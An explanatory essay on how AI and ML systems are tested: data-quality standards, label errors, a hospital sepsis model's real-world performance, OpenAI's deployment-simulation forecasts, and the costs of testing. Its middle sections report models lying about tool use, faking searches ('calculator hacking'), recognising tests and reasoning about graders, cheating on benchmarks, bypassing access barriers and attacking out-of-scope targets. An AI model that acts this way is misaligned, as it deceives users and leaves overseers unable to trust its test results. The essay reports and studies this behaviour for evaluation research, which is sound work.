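ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of international standards on data quality for machine learning. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), covers 23 data quality characteristics. Five belong to the data itself: accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness (whether the data is recent enough). Others, such as accessibility and portability, depend partly or wholly on the computer system. Another nine characteristics include balance, diversity, relevance, representativeness and similarity. European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in May 2025 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

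Most of the measures divide the number of items that meet a requirement by the number that should. The hard part is deciding whether an item meets it. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) say in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* that few organisations use the measures because the standards do not specify how to decide this. For example, the measure of syntactic accuracy counts syntactically accurate values but gives no method for recognising them.

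The team wrote software for 20 measures, most of which learn what normal data looks like from a clean sample. They then damaged half of the values in columns of a hospital dataset and recorded how far each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell:

| Measure | Half the values misspelled | Half the values replaced with others from the same column |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic accuracy (is it a valid value?) | −0.49 | 0.00 |
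| Semantic accuracy (is it the true value?) | −0.48 | −0.57 |
| Distribution of values | −0.37 | −0.14 |
| Completeness of values | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A mislabelled photograph is like a replaced value, because "cat" is a valid label even on a picture of a dog. Measures of completeness and valid form can't detect the mistake, and a measure of distribution barely changes if mistakes in one direction balance those in the other. In this software, a language model judges semantic accuracy, so the problem of judges that make mistakes arises here too. Jung and colleagues class representativeness as impossible to automate, because someone has to decide which population the data should represent. The EU's AI Act requires data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative", so organisations can't meet that duty with software alone.

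### Does cleaning the data help?

Jung and colleagues report that model performance fell along with the quality scores as they added errors. This shows that the scores respond to harmful defects, but the errors were artificial, affected up to half of the values, and were mostly spread at random. They added errors only to the test data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model trains on bad data.

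Northcutt and colleagues reported in 2019 that removing suspected errors from ImageNet before training raised accuracy moderately. Other researchers have concluded that wrong training labels are not a major concern, because large networks tolerate a fair amount of random error. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model can learn them. If the model used to guide the cleaning has also learned these errors, the cleaning may leave them in place.

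Correcting test labels often changes scores much more than rankings. The corrections to HLE raised every model's score without changing the order. Nearly a third of the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard had no correct label, but Guo found that correcting the answers changed the best model's accuracy by 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.2 to 2.2) and moved models in the top ten by at most two places. But *Jais 3* cites evidence that errors affect rankings in the worst MMLU subjects, and *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database-query tests in which corrections can reorder the methods.

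Correcting a share *e* of the labels can change the gap between two models by at most 2*e*, and only if one model matched every wrong label while the other gave the true answer each time. With 3.3% of labels wrong, the maximum is 6.6 percentage points. Most models make similar mistakes on the same items, so the real change is usually far smaller. A developer choosing between models 20 points apart doesn't need to correct these errors, but a developer who must show that a model exceeds 97% accuracy does, because even a perfect model would score 96.7% on the uncorrected labels.

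## Do test scores predict behaviour after release?

People who deploy a model usually treat its test score as a forecast. If the sign-reader gets 90% on last year's foggy photographs, the fleet's owner expects it to read about 90% of the signs its cars pass in fog next winter. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict results that can later be measured in use. To establish this, somebody has to measure the model again after release and compare the two results, even if the test had correct labels and a narrow confidence interval.

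Few developers publish both a model's test score and its failure rate after release. Data from use is usually private and rarely comes with correct answers. For example, nobody labels the millions of road signs that cars' cameras record. The system in use may also differ from the one tested, because developers keep adjusting it. If a developer cancels a release because of a bad score, they never learn how often the model would have failed.

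### A hospital model that did worse than its developer reported

Hospitals can compare a model's test scores with its behaviour after release because they record what happens to their patients. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

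Wong and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC) of Epic's sepsis model, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

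The gap arose partly because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes and the researchers defined it by clinical signs. Given this difference, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. But a hospital needs to know whether the alert identifies patients who are becoming ill, not those it will later bill for sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects infection, so an alert that follows the order adds little.

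*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other hospitals got AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients, and reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites.

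This time the developer's figure held up, but it was a poor guide to any one hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37. Between 13% and 26% of the patients above the threshold had sepsis.

The AUCs may also be somewhat inflated. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of the cases at Michigan. Their definition of sepsis also required doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders and so be counted as correct. Sepsis rates didn't change after the new version was introduced, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

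### Replaying past conversations

For chatbots, the most detailed comparison comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often a new model would misbehave by giving it real conversations that users had had with its predecessor. The method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
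2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a grader, here another language model, count each known kind. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The team made only three forecasts from these four releases, because it used the GPT-5 conversations only to forecast GPT-5.1. The grader tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools.

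The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses the April forecasts. After seeing the results, the team also corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

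The error factor is the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast, so a forecast of 15 and a forecast of 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5 if the true rate is 10. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5 across the forecasts. These are six of the 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
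|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools. It was off by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast suggested that this behaviour had nearly disappeared, but its rate more than tripled.

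### Was it better than the alternatives?

The simplest alternative to the simulation is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The team's main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would predict more accurately than this assumption, but the results did not support it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4 but not on average. In the published GPT-5.4 rates, the median error factor is about 1.5 for both methods, and the largest is 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the assumption of no change.

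Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

OpenAI argues that the behaviours that matter most are those whose rates change by a factor of 1.5 or more. GPT-5.4 had 11 of these, and the simulation was closer than the assumption of no change on eight. But choosing these cases favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 on every one. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change this much.

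The simulation has a clearer advantage over the test that OpenAI already used, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Nine of the 20 behaviours have such a set. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one of these nine behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test gave no prediction. Only the simulation was right in five cases, and the difficult prompts were never right when the simulation was wrong. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

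Scores on difficult test prompts can mislead because few users write such prompts. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate of unsafe answers on that topic in actual use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats with older models from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these chats, predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful for roughly comparing models but not for estimating how often a model will misbehave.

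### What the replays leave out

Replaying conversations cannot measure rare failures, which need the methods described earlier. OpenAI says these experiments could not measure failures that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages.

The forecasts also apply only to the kinds of conversation in the sample, which excluded business accounts, temporary chats, OpenAI's coding agent, access through other companies' software, and conversations with attached files. People may use a more capable model for tasks that no old conversation contains. So far, changes in what users ask have mattered less than flaws in the simulation. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, many of the largest errors remained. Without the flaws, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

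The same grader produced both the forecasts and the rates after release, so its mistakes do not show up as forecast errors. If the grader missed half of all hateful replies, the forecast and the later count could both be 20 per 100,000 when the true rate was 40. Using the same grader for both is a sensible way to check whether replayed conversations resemble real ones, but agreement between the forecast and the later rate is not evidence that the grader is right. For some behaviours, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal what the model is doing.

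The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had little testing. The team later ran a check and found that the search would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the team concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. That conclusion assumes the search finds every kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and the one success with calculator hacking is weak support for that assumption.

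Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and websites that change. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. The team therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A judge model then tried to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. At first it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. Once the simulating model had access to the original run, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

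### Models that recognise a test

A test can also fail to predict behaviour because the model recognises the test and acts differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured signs of it in GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

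| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The near-100% figures show that GPT-5.2 can identify these tests when asked, not that it did so while working on them. Most of the tests were recognisable from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Other companies' models can also identify tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that, in a 2025 experiment with 1,000 transcripts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83, and 0.95 for agent tasks.

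There is some direct evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Even then, it was at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models, so recognition accounts for only part of its good scores.

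Tests can also overstate how dangerous a model will be after release. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra hard security challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not mention internet access, the model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it believed this, the test overstates the danger. The institute has not yet established whether that was the reason.

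Evaluation awareness is rising in the newest models, and replaying real tasks no longer avoids it. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original runs. The comparison with the original runs is rough because they came from a mix of models. These replays were also less realistic than the earlier ones, since the judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 42.6% of the time.

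On the same tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Evaluation awareness could explain the gap, so OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed signs of it. GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. This is good evidence of a real improvement, though a model could be aware of being tested without writing it down.

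Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reports more such signs than GPT-6 Astra showed, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic says its own models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

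### When developers optimise for the score

A score can also stop predicting anything useful because developers work to raise it. Every test rewards something slightly different from what users want. The easiest way to raise the score may at first be to build a better model, but later it may be to exploit that difference. Training on leaked test questions is one way to do this, but a model can also learn to give the kind of answers a grader favours without having trained on the questions.

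HealthBench, OpenAI's health test, awards points for each useful item in an answer, so longer answers tend to score higher. GPT-5.5 had a raw score of 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764. After OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.6 Sol led by 57.0 to 56.5. Nothing suggests that OpenAI lengthened GPT-5.5's answers to win points, but any developer could gain about three points on this test by adding 500 characters.

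The problem is worse when a model cheats. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of software task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat at a higher rate than any public model that METR had evaluated, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

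| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR said that none of these figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Cheating rates also varied between models in tests by the security company Gray Swan, from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. A ranking made without checking for cheating could therefore favour the models that cheat most.

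Building tests from old failures creates a different bias. Suppose two models each fail independently on 5% of attack prompts. On a test set made only of prompts that defeated the first model, the first scores 0% and the second about 95%, although they are equally robust. OpenAI acknowledges this bias in the GPT-6 Astra card, where the older models did worse on jailbreak prompts that attackers had designed to defeat earlier models. Half of these prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. This helps check whether the new model merely learned one attacker's style, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

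Developers can reduce these problems by writing new tests after training ends. OpenAI did this with a test in which the model meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error, during office work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. GPT-6 Astra can't have trained on this test, so the improvement is more convincing than one on an old benchmark. The test becomes less useful for the next model if developers train on its results.

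## What testing costs and when it is worth it

Writing and running new tests for every model costs money. A test is worth its cost if the losses it prevents are likely to be larger, but testers usually know the cost much more accurately than the losses.

### Image classifiers: from one pass to 100,000

The computation needed to test an image classifier depends mainly on how many passes through the network each image requires. A forward pass produces an answer. A backward pass computes the gradient and takes roughly as much work as one or two forward passes, but the table below counts it as one pass.

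*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reports that running a network on 100,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image took about 15 seconds, or about 6,700 passes a second. The last column is calculated at that speed for the full test set of 10,000 images.

| Test | Passes per image | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 1.5 seconds |
| Interval bound propagation | about 2 | 3 seconds |
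| PGD, 20 rounds from three starts | 120 | 3 minutes |
| AutoAttack, if every image survives | more than 7,000 | 3 hours or more |
| Randomised smoothing | 100,100 | 42 hours |

AutoAttack's two PGD variants run 1,000 iterations in total, each with a forward and a backward pass, and Square Attack adds 5,000 forward passes. Once one attack succeeds on an image, the remaining attacks can skip it, so robust models take the most computation to test. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), AutoAttack needed about 16 times as many forward passes for a model with 65.88% robust accuracy as for one with 1.35%.

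For networks of this size, computing time is a poor reason to use a weak attack. It matters more for larger images and networks. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet photograph, so certifying all 50,000 would take one machine like theirs about 64 days.

### Agents: hundreds or thousands of dollars per pass

An agent may call its model dozens of times on a single task, and each call costs money. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, list what one pass over several benchmarks cost with the same agent software and different models. These are three of the five:

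| Benchmark | Tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | $297 | $122 | $1,305 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $935 | $760 | $715 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (software problems with images) | 517 | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 |

The cost of running a benchmark depends on the model being tested. In *VibeVideoBench* (2026), which has agents make videos by writing code, the average cost per task ranged from $0.32 to $15.38. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the systems with the best value for money, with 4.11 at $8.19 per task, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 3.91 at $0.47.

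Testing costs more when testers compare many systems. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to watch a video of a task and rebuild the scene in a simulator, with a robot that performs the task. Testing nine systems once on 222 tasks took about $9,700 in model fees and 286 GPU-hours for scoring. Two systems accounted for 63% of the fees. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) puts the total cost of 242 agent runs on a public leaderboard at about $46,000, mostly for a single attempt at each task.

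A single attempt at each task leaves a wide margin of error. In *Timeline-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, each agent's success rate has a margin of about 11 points, so the researchers can't tell the top agents apart. Halving that margin would take four times as many similar tasks, and some runs already cost $41. Detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified would take about nine runs at $760 each, or about $6,800 for one system. Detecting a one-point gain would take about 36 runs and cost about $27,400.

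Some teams test less when each test takes a long time. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026) tested agents on only 39 questions because one coding agent took about 30 minutes per question. A success rate based on 39 questions can have a margin of error of up to 16 percentage points.

Cost is sometimes a weak reason for leaving out error bars. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) tested ten models once each on 1,295 questions and called the cost of repeating this "prohibitive". The evaluation had cost about $350, so five runs would have cost about $1,750. Published costs can be too low, however. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents for robotics, warns that published figures may cover only the run that produced the result and omit abandoned runs.

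### Human labels and expert graders

In many tests, human labour costs more than computing. Human annotation took about 200 hours for *MiraBench* (2026), which tests models that predict the results of a robot's actions. Testing each additional model takes 3 to 12 GPU-hours. If people cost $30 an hour and a GPU costs $4 an hour, the annotation would cost about $6,000 and each new model $12 to $48. The cost per model therefore falls as the test set is reused, until the answers leak into training data or the labels go out of date.

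Grading open-ended answers by hand takes time in every round of testing. In *Risky-Bench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on 750 tasks and had two people check every automatic judgement, about 10,500 checks in all. At five minutes each, the checks would take 875 hours. The checkers corrected fewer than 5% of the judgements. Checking a random 500 judgements would have taken about a tenth of the time and estimated the correction rate to within about two percentage points, but it would have left most of the errors uncorrected.

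Automatic graders are far cheaper than human ones. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), 17 models each judged 630 pairs of items for $340 in total, or about three cents per judgement. Five minutes of a person's time at $30 an hour costs $2.50, about 80 times as much. A doctor who charges $150 an hour and takes 20 minutes to grade a medical answer costs $50 per answer, more than the most expensive run in *Timeline-Bench*. It is sensible to use an automatic grader for everything and pay people to check a random sample, along with the answers that affect the result most.

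### Stopping runs early

Shi and colleagues cut costs by ending an agent's run once its outcome looks certain. In one 45-step run, the agent made its only code change at step 23 and spent the rest of the run checking it. Their software, EarlyEval, learns from past runs of other agents. After each step, one classifier estimates the chance of success and another the chance of failure, and the run stops if either estimate is high enough.

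On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs early at a 95% confidence threshold and saved 26% of steps. Agents' success rates changed by 1.1 points on average, and the ranking of 16 agents hardly changed. Lowering the threshold to 75% saved 63% of steps, but success rates changed by 4.1 points, more than the improvement many papers report.

The errors can also favour some agents over others. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the researchers ranked agents using only the failure classifier because the success classifier was unreliable. In the comparison that excluded past runs of the same model, this lowered the scores of 37 agents by 2.0 points on average, and those of two of the three leading agents by 3.6 and 4.6 points. One possible reason is that the classifier learns from weaker agents which runs will fail, and a stronger agent may recover from the same position.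 A developer testing a big improvement should therefore let some of the runs that the classifier would stop continue to the end, to check its predictions.

### Choosing which tasks to run

Testers can also run fewer tasks, but the best choice of tasks depends on whether they want to estimate an agent's success rate or find its failures. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared 14 ways of choosing tasks on ten agent benchmarks, and none was best for both.

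When the budget allowed a fifth of the tasks, category partition gave the best estimates of the success rate on five of the ten benchmarks. It sorts tasks into groups by features such as type, source and length, and takes one from each group in turn. For GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, running the 100 tasks it chose out of 500 cut the cost from $225 to $47 and gave an estimate that was off by 0.8 points. A random 100 would typically be off by about three points, though the 0.8 is one example and partly luck.

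When a language model rated how hard each SWE-bench Verified task looked and the hardest were run first, 53.0% of the selected tasks exposed a failure, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks. A developer looking for bugs therefore finds almost twice as many for the same money. But the 53.0% is a poor estimate of how often the agent fails overall, because the method deliberately picks hard tasks.

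A third aim is to rank agents. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that all agents or no agents solve don't help rank them. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. In the hardest check, on agents built with unfamiliar software, the best selection method put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predicting their actual scores was harder, and the share of the variation in full scores that the smaller sets explained fell from 90% to 65%. The filter also needs results from earlier agents and enough tasks of medium difficulty, but the SciCode benchmark had only four such tasks.

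Ndzomga recommends using the reduced sets for routine comparisons and the full benchmark for setting up a leaderboard, checking for drift, and testing models with major new capabilities. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a partial run can save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks. For example, a company that needs an agent for database work should check that the reduced set still has enough database tasks.

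### Repeating the prompts most likely to fail

If a few attempts at each prompt find no failures, a tester can use the remaining budget on the prompts that look riskiest. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tried this with 5,694 safety prompts and two small open models, sampling five responses to each prompt. For one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts produced no unsafe response. When the researchers sampled 150 more responses to each prompt, 790 of the 4,923 produced at least one unsafe response.

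Software trained on the first five responses used each prompt's wording and meaning to predict whether it would fail. Testing only the tenth of prompts that looked riskiest would have taken about 74,000 responses instead of 738,000. It would have found 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma 3n, compared with the 10% expected from a random tenth. That is many more failures per response than random testing would find, but it still misses about three quarters or more of the hidden failures. The simpler method of choosing the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well for Qwen.

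Some of the hidden failures may be grading errors. One of the researchers graded 200 responses by hand, and the automatic grader agreed on only 80% of them. False alarms add up over 150 responses per prompt.

### Cheaper attacks and certificates

Some methods reduce the computation needed for image tests with almost no loss in the tests' accuracy. Adaptive Auto Attack starts its searches in directions that have already worked on the same model and gives up on images that look hardest to break. On nearly 50 defended models, it used on average 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack. It also found slightly more errors, lowering measured robust accuracy by about 0.1 points. But it relies on gradients throughout, so it lacks the independent check that Square Attack provides. Another option is to run a fast attack before all four of AutoAttack's components,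 so that fewer images reach the slow ones. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) reports that this made AutoAttack up to twice as fast.

Cutting down AutoAttack itself is riskier. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, used a quarter of the test images, 40 rounds instead of 100, and no FAB attack, which made robust accuracies about 0.5 points too high. Wang argues that this doesn't affect comparisons because every model was tested the same way. That is true only if the weaker attack misses about as many errors on each model, which is doubtful when one model's defence interferes with gradients.

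*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) chooses the number of noisy copies separately for each image instead of using a fixed number. This made certification more than three times faster and reduced the certified radius by at most about 0.05, a tenth of the usual L2 limit.

### When a test is worth its price

A test is worth running if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its price plus the expected cost of its false alarms:

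net gain = *p* × *c* × *L* − *T* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

Here *p* is the chance that the model has a defect, *c* is the share of such defects that the test catches, and *L* is the loss from releasing a model with the defect. *T* is the cost of the test, *f* is the chance of a false alarm when there is no defect, and *F* is the cost of each false alarm, such as the cost of delaying a release while engineers investigate.

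Suppose a defect would cost $1,000,000, and a $10,000 test catches 60% of such defects. The test raises a false alarm 10% of the time, and each false alarm costs $20,000.

| Chance of a defect | Expected loss prevented | Price of the test | Expected cost of false alarms | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30,000 | $10,000 | $1,900 | $18,100 |
| 2% | $12,000 | $10,000 | $1,960 | $40 |
| 1% | $6,000 | $10,000 | $1,980 | −$5,980 |

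The test breaks even when the chance of a defect is just under 2%. This assumes that fixing a defect costs nothing. If a fix costs $200,000, the net gain at a 5% chance of a defect falls to $12,100 and the break-even chance rises to about 2.5%. The calculation also assumes that the developer acts on the result, since the test prevents no loss if the developer would release the model whatever the test found.

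A cheaper test can be the better choice even if it catches fewer defects. Suppose another test costs $1,000 and catches 40% of defects, with the same false alarms. At a 1% chance of a defect, it gains $1,020, whereas the full test loses money. The full test is the better choice only when the chance of a defect is above 4.5%. It therefore makes sense to run cheap tests on every small update and save the expensive ones for major changes, where defects are more likely.

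False alarms can remove much of the gain from testing. If the false-alarm rate is 64%, as in the uncorrected bias audit, rather than 10%, the gain at a 5% chance of a defect falls from $18,100 to $7,840.

The rule is least useful for rare catastrophes. If the loss were $1 billion, the same $10,000 test would break even at a defect probability of about 1 in 50,000. Developers can rarely estimate such a small probability well enough to know whether it is above or below the break-even point. They should usually run the test anyway, because it costs so little compared with the possible loss.

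### How well anyone knows the benefits

Prices are easy to look up, but few studies measure the benefit side of the formula, which includes the catch rate. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by planting faults. Ordinary test images exposed about 44% of the faulty networks that Kim and colleagues made, and that catch rate would lower the net gain in the example from $18,100 to $10,100. But planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

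Other studies show that testing finds serious problems but don't put a value on them. Estimating the loss from the cases that Epic's first sepsis model missed would require knowing how many of those patients suffered harm that a better alert would have prevented. OpenAI's replays could have caught calculator hacking before release, but that doesn't show how much users would have gained from an earlier fix.

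There is also little evidence on what it costs to comply with testing rules. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost the supplier of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, between €6,000 and €7,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. These forecasts were made before the standards existed and covered duties such as record-keeping as well as testing. They look low for agents, since ten passes over SWE-bench Multimodal with the most expensive model in Shi and colleagues' table would cost $22,700.

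### Who pays and who benefits

The developer usually pays for a test, but much of the loss it prevents would have fallen on other people. In the example with a 5% chance of a defect, suppose the developer would bear only a fifth of the $1,000,000 loss and users the rest. The test prevents an expected loss of only $6,000 for the developer, so running it leaves the developer $5,900 worse off on average. Society still gains $18,100 on average. The developer gains from this test only if its share of the loss would be at least about 40%.

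A test can be worth its cost to buyers as a group but not to any one of them. If a $10,000 test would save each of 100 hospitals $1,000, no hospital has a financial reason to pay for it alone, though together they would save $90,000 after paying for the test. The University of Michigan paid for its study of the sepsis model, but the findings were useful to hundreds of other hospitals. Independent researchers can supply such tests, but Ndzomga warns that the cost of agent benchmarks shuts out small labs. That leaves more of the testing to large developers, who can choose which results to publish.

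Liability can give developers more reason to test. A law such as Illinois's ban on AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment shifts some of the loss from rejected applicants to the employer. A bias test can then pay for itself even when a defect is less likely, and the employer has more reason to ask its supplier for a test.
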